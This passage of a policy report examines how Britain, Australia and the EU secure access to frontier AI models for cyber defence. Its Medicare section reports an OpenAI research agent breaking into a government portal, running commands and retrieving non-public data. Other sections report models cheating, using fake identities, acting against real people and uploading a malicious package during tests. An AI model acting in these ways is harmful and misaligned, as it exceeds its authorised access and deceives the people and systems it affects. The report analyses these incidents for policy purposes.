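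The arrangement dates from a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers agreed to such tests. In 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. The memoranda that Britain has since signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no legal force, so a developer can still refuse access.

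In return, developers get the work of more than a hundred specialists at public expense. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A company that hears about a jailbreak from AISI can fix it before criminals find it, and can tell customers that an outside body has examined its product. Britain has also not passed a law aimed at frontier developers, though none of the memoranda makes that part of the exchange.

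### The September request

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported the White House's request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

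A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If it had, it had not stopped AISI from helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case of a model that AISI did not receive. Anthropic had limited it to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Given Politico's report, the most likely reason is a request from Washington.

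*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the list. Neither company confirmed this. All three had launched by the time the story appeared, so AISI could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer. But it would have missed the chance to report problems before launch and had to test the models with their safeguards on.

How much Britain loses by coming second depends on the developer's timetable. If a company finishes a model 45 days before its planned launch and American officials use the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI has 15 days to test it. If the company finishes only 30 days before launch, AISI has none, even though nobody has formally excluded it. Letting both institutes test at the same time would avoid this without delaying the American review. The official said the United States should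 go first because its own systems needed protection. That is a reason for Americans to start repairing their networks first, but a weaker reason to make AISI wait, since AISI would mainly be measuring the model.

### How access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied privately and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reports of the September request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request was wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph's list included a company that had never stopped giving AISI access.

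Narayan confirmed the outcome to Parliament the next day. He described talks with the developers and the US government at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the king had gathered AI companies, and at the United Nations in New York. He said the purpose was to "retain" access, though that word overstates the access Britain had, given what had happened with Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was already testing the latest models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but none from Anthropic or OpenAI.

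Better evidence that access had returned came later in the autumn, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The British statement does not say what, if anything, Britain offered in exchange, or whether AISI must still wait for American tests to finish. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the newest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). This seems right, because a minister obtained the access by talking to the right people, and a different minister or worse relations with Washington could produce a different result.

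### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, and that independent tests before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). In the same interview, he pointed out that the best models come first from the United States and later from China, and concluded that no country could pass such a law on its own (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

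British ministers have not always taken this view. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to consult on binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that, as recently as September 2026, a government spokesperson said ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. The following week, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Labour MP Liam Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

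Reynolds is right only if a British law would make developers or the US government withhold models that they would otherwise have supplied, and if that loss would do more harm than the tests prevented. Even a small risk of withdrawal could be enough, because losing the best models would do Britain great harm. If that harm were a hundred times what the tests prevented, a law that raised the risk by more than one percentage point would do more harm than good. But he gave no estimate of the risk, the harm or the benefit, so the argument has to rest on precedent and on the incentives of the companies and the US government.

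It also matters which kind of access Reynolds meant. Britain could lose AISI's early look at a model while British firms and hospitals kept buying it, or the reverse, since the precedents show that one kind of access can exist without the other. He seems to have meant access to the models themselves. British officials feared that a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays.

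| Episode | AISI's testing access | British commercial access | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Missing for some models | No reported effect | Developers' choice |
| June 2026 | Presumably lost with everyone else's | Fable 5 lost for 18 days | US export order |
| September 2026 | Lost for at least Mythos 5.1 | No reported effect on general sales | US request |

Britain had no frontier AI law in any of these cases, so holding back from regulation did not secure access. A law might still have made a difference, since the government might have had more trouble getting the September decision reversed if it had just imposed a legal duty on American companies.

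### Would developers withhold their models?

The best evidence on commercial access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI. It compared when 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made between June 2018 and May 2026, reached the United States, the EU and Britain. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

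So Reynolds is right that rules can lead to a loss of access, but the rules responsible were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data to train models. Such laws can make part of a model's training unlawful after the company has already done it. A duty to have the finished model tested would be easier to meet, at least for a developer that already sends its models to AISI.

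The percentages also make the delays look more serious than they were. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU did once, when Claude 3 Opus reached its web users 71 days late. A wait that long would put a defender with a one-month lead over attackers about six weeks behind them. But Anthropic gave European software developers access to the model on the same day as in America, so a security team building Claude into a scanning tool would have lost no time.

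If a new law raised Britain's rate of delay to the EU's, about 15 more models would be delayed or missing over eight years, or roughly two a year, assuming as many releases as in GovAI's set. This would do some harm, and could do a lot if one of those models were the best at finding flaws, but it is much less than the general loss of access that Reynolds described. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that he wanted policymakers to be "calibrated" to the risk of delay, which is compatible with passing a law.

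The EU's AI Act is the closest comparison to the law that Reynolds opposes. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and officials could not enforce them until August 2026. After enforcement became possible, OpenAI still supplied GPT-6 Astra promptly to ENISA, a European public body, but it is too early to draw broader conclusions from this.

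Developers also have commercial reasons to stay. If Anthropic stopped selling in Britain to avoid a test, OpenAI and Google could take its customers by agreeing to be tested. Reynolds warned that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Britain would have no companies to regulate only if every leading developer left, each giving up its British revenue and trusting the others to do the same. One company might still withhold one model, particularly if the test were slow or exposed trade secrets.

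Testing access is easier to withdraw, because a developer earns nothing directly from it. But if developers value AISI's tests as much as ministers say, making the tests compulsory should not drive many away. If it would, the voluntary arrangement was never very secure. The best reply on Reynolds's side is that a duty differs from a favour even when the test is the same, because it brings penalties, deadlines that the company does not control and an example for other countries to copy. A developer could sensibly welcome AISI's help and still resist being legally bound to accept it.

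### Would Washington stop them?

The US government is more likely to cut off Britain's access. It has interrupted that access twice in 2026, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Butcher expected Britain and the United States to clash over regulation as soon as the October deal was done. GovAI's researchers also suggest that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

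In both cases, though, American officials gave security reasons: a jailbreak and the risk of foreign military use in June, and the protection of American systems in September. Neither episode shows that Washington would withhold models to punish a regulation it disliked. It might, since the September request showed how little effort withholding them takes. But an administration willing to bargain with access could also do so in a dispute over trade or defence spending, and leaving AI unregulated would not prevent that.

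Britain has moved some way towards regulation. On 19 October, a week after Narayan announced that access was secure, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan, argues that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusing. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

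Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, and the reach of the powers will depend on that legislation. Narayan had told Parliament a week earlier that he was considering how organisations should report near misses, reduce risks from AI and share lessons from incidents.

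The amendment is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Reynolds's argument, that any legal step towards requiring tests endangers access, because the government took such a step seven weeks before he spoke. A narrower version, that a duty to test every frontier model before release would endanger access, is consistent with the amendment, because rules for models used in essential services would affect fewer launches. AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra also show that the amendment did not immediately end the institute's work with OpenAI. But ministers have yet to use the power, so this is weak evidence of how developers or Washington would react if they did.

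Smith objects that Britain needs fast access to foreign models for its own cyber defence. Her example is a flaw that someone had just found, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind 70% of websites. The example supports her point that Britain benefits from American models, but it does not show that a test would have kept those tools from Britain. Her other evidence is GovAI's 7% figure, which mostly reflects data protection law.

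### What critics want instead

According to Constantin, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in the week before Reynolds's interview that tests before release should become the norm. This need not mean a law, since a norm can also come from an agreement between governments or pressure from large customers. But her view is awkward for Reynolds, because an intelligence chief has good reason to value relations with Washington, and she evidently did not think the subject too dangerous to raise.

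Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The claim that no single country can act is therefore too broad. Britain cannot control what OpenAI builds in San Francisco, but it can require models to be tested before they are sold to British customers, as governments do with medicines and cars. It would have more influence over some developers, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London although an American company owns it.

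A condition on sales would still leave two gaps. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months without selling it in Britain, and anyone in Britain could download an open-weight model never offered for sale there. In its November report, Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes both problems among ten gaps in the British system, citing weak controls on internal use and on irreversible releases. It suggests Britain may need a combination of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, on which it has asked for evidence ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

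The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the developer's. A law might not guarantee early access either, if the US government forbade a company to comply. But it could decide who has the final say over models sold in Britain when AISI and the developer disagree. AISI cannot settle such disagreements at present, however good its access.

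Other critics wanted more than tests. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that developers should pause training. Reynolds's argument is stronger against a British pause than against a test. A pause would accomplish little while American and Chinese companies carried on, but those companies could pass a test and then sell their models.

Narayan offered a different defence of the government's approach in his October speech. He noted that early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. He used this example to argue that expertise matters as well as legislation. AISI does have expertise that most regulators lack, but the factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. Britain set up AISI without a comparable right of access and is still deciding whether to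 grant one.

### Can AISI criticise the companies it relies on?

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI's published work gives some indication of how it handles this.

Results about what a model can do are a poor test of independence. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra were alarming, but they also gave OpenAI's customers evidence that the model was the strongest available. Findings about bad behaviour and weak safeguards are a better test, since a developer gains little from their publication.

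AISI has published such findings. In July it reported that models had cheated and that Mythos 5 had used fake identities. In August it disclosed that agents had acted against real people, which embarrassed AISI as well as the developers. If AISI only wanted to please the developers who supply its models, it would have withheld at least some of these findings.

The loss of Mythos 5.1 was probably not punishment for these reports, since Anthropic also left out ENISA, and the White House made its request to OpenAI too. But AISI's staff could not have been sure of that at the time, and even a suspicion of punishment might make them more careful with the next report.

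It is harder to judge what AISI leaves out. Only AISI and the developers know which findings it reported privately, how it worded them and whether the companies fixed the problems before launch. MPs cannot tell from a total of "dozens" of vulnerabilities whether one company ignored half of those in its own model. Much of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak helps attackers. But AISI could publish how many serious problems it found and how many the developer fixed, some months after each launch. It could also list the models it asked for and did not get. If developers objected to figures like these, that would be useful evidence about how much freedom the voluntary arrangement allows.

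Pressure could also come from governments. American officials reportedly told CAISI, their own institute, to temporarily stop publishing model reviews. The British government, which runs AISI, lobbied Washington to restore its access, so a minister might not want AISI to embarrass an American company during a negotiation. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on goodwill, but it could also make the tests worse. A developer that wants help may supply an early version with its safeguards off and lend engineers to explain how it works, while one that is forced to hand over a model can wait until the last permitted day and answer only the questions the law covers. A law could reduce this risk by specifying how early AISI gets the model and in what form, and by leaving enforcement to a separate regulator so that developers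 could still speak openly to the testers. British officials worry that even a separate regulator would put AISI's access at risk. If they are right, the companies' cooperation already depends on Britain not regulating them, and AISI is less independent than its published reports suggest.

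## How Australia and the European Union seek access to models built elsewhere

Australia and the European Union want the same models as Britain and the United States, but have less to negotiate with. Neither has a developer comparable to Anthropic or OpenAI, and when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, neither had a testing institute as experienced as AISI. Australia has mostly bargained, using data centre sites and possibly its copyright law. EU law lets officials examine a model but does not require a company to supply one.

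### Australia's agreements with companies and allies

Australia signed agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft in April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges" between Anthropic and bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. It has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in tenders.

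Anthropic (2026) described the deal more generously, saying it would share its findings on new models' abilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. It compared the deal to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view. The signed text does not promise that Australia will see models before release, though a reader of the announcement might expect it.

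The agreement with Microsoft relates more directly to cyber defence. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will continue its Cyber Shield project with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). State governments also make their own deals. Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that South Australia signed a memorandum with OpenAI.

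Australia has also signed agreements with allied governments, starting with Canada in March. In May its AI Safety Institute, which the government was still setting up, became a partner of AISI. The two institutes will share information on AI capabilities and how to test them, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions possible staff exchanges. AISI can share its methods and some of its results with Australia, but it did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September, so it had no early findings on that model to pass on.

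### The case for training models in Australia

On 18 September, ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency already had the most advanced models available, but she worried that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that she and other officials wanted American developers to train frontier models in Australia. Bradshaw said this would make access more resilient and bring expertise into the country, and suggested that the government could require companies to let it test new models early.

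Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, was more worried about a deliberate shutdown. He said the armed forces could not depend on technology based abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

These arguments mix up training and hosting. Training is the long computation that produces a model's parameters, and hosting is running the finished model for its users. A developer could train a model in Queensland and still serve Australian customers from Virginia. If a cable fails or a company cuts off its foreign customers, ASD needs a working copy on machines it can reach, regardless of where the developer trained the model.

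Local training would not put the developer out of reach of American law either. An American company would still have to obey an order like the one Washington issued in June, even if the model were in a Sydney data centre. If Australia ordered the company to keep the service running, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and its headquarters and most of its revenue are in the United States.

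A copy on the government's own machines would give better protection. Anthropic could neither alter nor switch off the copies of Claude running on Pentagon systems, and a contract could give ASD something similar. But getting the parameters to Australia would be difficult. Lawyers doubted in June that using a model remotely counts as an export, but sending its parameters to a foreign government would much more clearly be one. Training the model in Australia might help, because the parameters would already be there. Even so, the copy would fall behind within months unless the company kept supplying new versions.

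Secrecy rules also leave Australia dependent on foreign developers. Australia can mark a document for Australian eyes only, but Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that the marking does not determine who controls a capability built from the information in it. An agency that adapts an American model using classified records can keep those records to itself but still depends on the model's maker.

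Training models locally could give the host country influence over the company that builds them. A company can make countries compete for a data centre before it builds one, but once it has spent the money, it has more to lose from a quarrel with its host. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in his work on foreign-owned mines and oil wells. AI chips lose their value faster than a mine does, though, so the company can bargain again every few years when it decides whether to replace them.

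The companies are now using their leverage. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and others were offering billions in data centre investment in return for an exception to copyright law, and that the governing Labor Party was split. An official told the September inquiry that copyright was the developers' "key concern". The government was considering letting developers train on Australian works if they signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Writers and musicians would therefore bear part of the cost of a policy meant to improve national security, and many of them say the current law is adequate.

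Most public bodies may not need access to the newest models. In an advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, and referred them to ASD's existing advice on basic security. This weakens the argument that the whole government urgently needs the newest models. It is compatible with Bradshaw's case if she was speaking mainly for ASD, which has to understand new attacks on everyone's behalf.

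### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics website, which Services Australia runs.

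| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
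| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | 96 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. The model did retrieve some data that was not public. Albanese said officials did not believe it had obtained personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), an early report, said that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

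OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then waited at least 29 days before reporting it to an address meant for tips from the public. The choice of address is odd, because OpenAI had announced a partnership with Australia in July to give the country's defenders access to restricted models, so by September it must have had Australian officials it could contact directly. OpenAI and Australia had negotiated or just begun the partnership around the time of the breach, apparently without knowing about the breach.

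OpenAI apologised in late September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament in October and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

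### What the government decided to do

The prime minister's department reviewed the incident in *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first report "inadequate" but the company's cooperation since then constructive. The review also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks, but that staff were unsure how novel this incident was, so nobody considered the wider consequences early on.

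The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that do not report cyber incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that officials will consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. New laws could start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health* (2026).

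A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of documenting it, Services Australia would have known at least 26 days sooner. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and no reporting deadline can start before the company notices. To notice sooner, OpenAI would have to monitor its agents as they work. The planned checks might encourage this if inspectors examine how a company runs its tests as well as the model itself.

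Australia also plans to make independent checks compulsory for AI companies while asking the same companies for access and investment. This will soon test the argument Reynolds made against a similar British law, that a country taking such a step would lose its access. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep supplying ASD after the Australian law takes effect, his argument will look much weaker.

### Relying on a supplier that is also a risk

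An Australian boycott of OpenAI's models would not have protected the portal. The agent attacked Services Australia from outside, over the internet, and would have done so whether or not any Australian agency was an OpenAI customer. A country that stops using OpenAI's models loses a defensive tool and remains just as exposed to the company's mistakes.

Changing supplier doesn't solve the problem either. The day before the EU confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

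The more serious weakness is that the supplier knows most about the danger and has reasons to delay sharing what it knows. Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in the portal three days before she said this, and the public did not hear of it until five days after. Access to a company's best models had not given ASD a reliable way to learn about that company's accidents. A government could make reporting accidents a condition of the partnership, with a named contact on each side and a deadline for calling them.

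Dependence may also make a government reluctant to punish a supplier. PM&C recommends both stricter reporting rules and encouraging frontier companies to set up research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage". Those aims can conflict, since a minister trying to attract a data centre worth billions has a reason to be lenient with its owner. There is no evidence that this happened with OpenAI. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

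Ordinary security work would have helped protect the server, whoever the intruder was. The flaw let anyone who found it send commands to a public server, and a criminal might have found it first. In October, Australian agencies had to take several websites offline and patch them after researchers used AI to find flaws in the programming language PHP. PM&C's review recommends replacing old technology and making more use of AI in defence, so ASD could sensibly use its models to scan public portals like this one.

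### What Europe was offered, and when

The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it had any way to require it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups warned the Commission, the EU's executive, that its rules were not ready for AI hacking tools. They wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but The Next Web reports that the company declined, citing short notice.

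Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model. But the EU first had to set up a secure way of using it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides still had to agree on terms. The export order then interrupted the process, and ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model.

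The comparison with OpenAI, which supplied GPT-6 Astra within about a week, is slightly unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI already had a partnership with ENISA when Astra came out, while Anthropic and ENISA were working out terms for the first time. Anthropic's next model will allow a fairer comparison.

Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Project Glasswing in June, so it is harder to find out what access European banks got. A European bank could apply to OpenAI's programme like any other company. Bank supervisors would want to know who has access, because a flaw in shared payment software affects banks whether or not they have the model.

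The five-month wait for Mythos probably did less harm than its length might suggest. ENISA advises national authorities and runs a database of vulnerabilities, but it does not maintain most of the networks that need patching. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread. Mythos did not exist yet, so defenders had already gained a good deal from ordinary models.

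### Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that neither Britain nor Australia has. The Commission has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check that the developer is following the rules. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The AI Office can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

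None of this obliges a company to offer its model in Europe, because the Act only sets conditions for models on the EU market. In the spring, the EU's legal position was therefore weakest on Mythos, the model it most wanted to see. If Anthropic supplied Mythos to even one company in the EU, the Commission could argue that it was on the market, since the Act also covers models supplied free of charge in the course of business. A developer could avoid that argument by leaving out European organisations, but ENISA wanted them included.

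The powers also cover testing the model, not using it for defence. The AI Office can examine Mythos to see whether Anthropic has controlled its risks, but Article 92 gives a hospital in Lyon no right to scan its software with the model. If the tests showed that the risks were not controlled, the Commission could use another article to restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, leaving European defenders with less access than before.

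Other laws would not easily secure access either. EU competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to supply its customers or rivals, but the cases take years, and Anthropic could argue that it is not dominant because it competes with OpenAI. The EU could pass a law like the American Defense Production Act, but would struggle to enforce it against a company whose model runs on American servers, especially if the US government had forbidden the company to comply.

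The Commission had said that it would seek access to models if necessary, but has not said whether the Act or the political pressure helped ENISA get Mythos 5. A legal power can be useful even if nobody uses it, because a company may prefer to agree terms before it receives an official demand. But it can also make companies more cautious, and RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The office had 36 people when enforcement began, about a third of the number of technical experts at AISI, so it will need outside help to test models as often as companies release them.

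### Ways of reducing dependence

A government that gains access through bargaining or legal powers is still using somebody else's model. It could instead build its own or share the work with other countries.

| Approach | What it can secure | What it leaves exposed | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Early access, and perhaps local hosting or training | US orders, and changes in company policy | Months for access, years for a training site |
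| Legal powers | Information and a right to test | A company can stay out of the market | In force in the EU; 2027 at the earliest in Australia |
| Domestic models and computing | A model that no foreign government can withdraw | A weaker model, and imported chips | Years |
| Pooling among allies | Shared test results, staff and costs | Partners rely on the same developers | Months for information, years for a joint model |

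Australian technology companies want the government to build domestic AI capability from the ground up. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that they told a parliamentary committee the government should buy from local firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The companies have a commercial interest in this advice, but they are right that a training site owned by OpenAI would not make Australia independent of OpenAI.

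Europe is trying to build its own models. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, started work in February 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages and should finish in early 2028. Its three-year budget is €37.4 million, less than half the value of the free use that Anthropic promised its first Glasswing partners. OpenEuroLLM may well produce a good model for tasks such as translating forms into Estonian or answering questions about Portuguese law, but nothing in its budget or aims suggests that the model could match Mythos at finding flaws.

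The gap matters more in cyber defence than in translation. Suppose a domestic model were two years behind the frontier. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the longest hacking tasks it could manage would be only about 3% as long as those the leading model could. A defender would do much better with an open-weight model a few months behind. Some governments already start from open-weight models. RUSI mentions that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

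More money would narrow the gap. RUSI describes a British coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These centres could train much stronger models than OpenEuroLLM's, but Europe would still have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia, an American company, and compete with American developers for researchers.

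For cyber defence, domestic computing capacity may be a better investment than a domestic model. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November that the country reserve some computing capacity for its own use and set conditions for companies that train models there (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). A government with its own machines could run the best open-weight model available at the time, or a closed model if its developer agreed to supply a copy, without having to predict now which developer will be ahead in 2028.

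Countries can pool information most easily. Australia, Canada and Britain can divide up the testing of a new model and warn each other about incidents, which OpenAI failed to do for Australia. But their agreements would not give them a replacement if all three lost access to the same American model on the same day. A jointly owned data centre could provide one, but its members would have to decide beforehand whose networks it would scan first.

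## Proposals for deciding which defenders get access first

Allies that shared a data centre would have to choose whose networks to scan first. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced a similar choice since April about which defenders get access first. The most detailed published method for making this choice comes from a 2025 paper that predates Mythos. It proposed "differential access", or arranging access to AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The paper criticises developers for usually restricting models based on how people could misuse them, without asking which defenders could use them safely.

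### Three approaches

The "promote access" approach is for models with modest abilities. The developer makes the model available to everyone, perhaps publishing its parameters, and uses discounts, grants or technical help to encourage defenders to adopt it.

The "Manage Access" approach is for riskier models and sorts users into tiers. In the paper's example, a maker of operating systems gets the full model with few safeguards. A smaller security vendor can use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

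A deny-by-default policy is meant for models that could give a criminal gang the cyber capabilities of a state. Only a handful of organisations would use such a model directly. Others might receive its results as a service, such as a simulated attack on their network and a list of the weaknesses it found.

To choose between these approaches, a developer rates the model from 0 to 6 on a scale based on AISI's. Level 3 corresponds to a professional with three to ten years' experience, and levels 5 and 6 correspond to state hackers. The developer rates each skill separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 at one skill and 5 at another counts as a 5. The paper does not set cutoff scores for each approach because the choice also depends on the defenders, so two developers could give the same model the same rating and still restrict it differently.

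The paper also suggests widening access once open models are as good as the developer's own. By that reasoning, Mythos 5 should be much easier to get now than in June, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably in AISI's tests. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi at writing exploits, so Anthropic would still have a reason to restrict exploit writing in Mythos 5. A developer following this rule would have to reconsider its restrictions every few months.

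### Three groups of defenders

The paper ranks defenders by how much others depend on them and by how well they could use and protect a powerful model. "Keystone defenders", which score high on both, include Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and agencies such as CISA and the NCSC. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power and water companies, matter just as much but lack the staff or security to use the model well. Both groups get priority, followed by "force multipliers" such as independent bug hunters. Force multipliers would also be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jumped, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

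There is some evidence for starting with keystone defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that access let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them. Researchers who would otherwise have found those flaws moved on to other code, so part of the benefit reached firms without access. This indirect benefit probably goes mostly to software that researchers already like to study, which is unlikely to include the software that controls a small town's water pumps.

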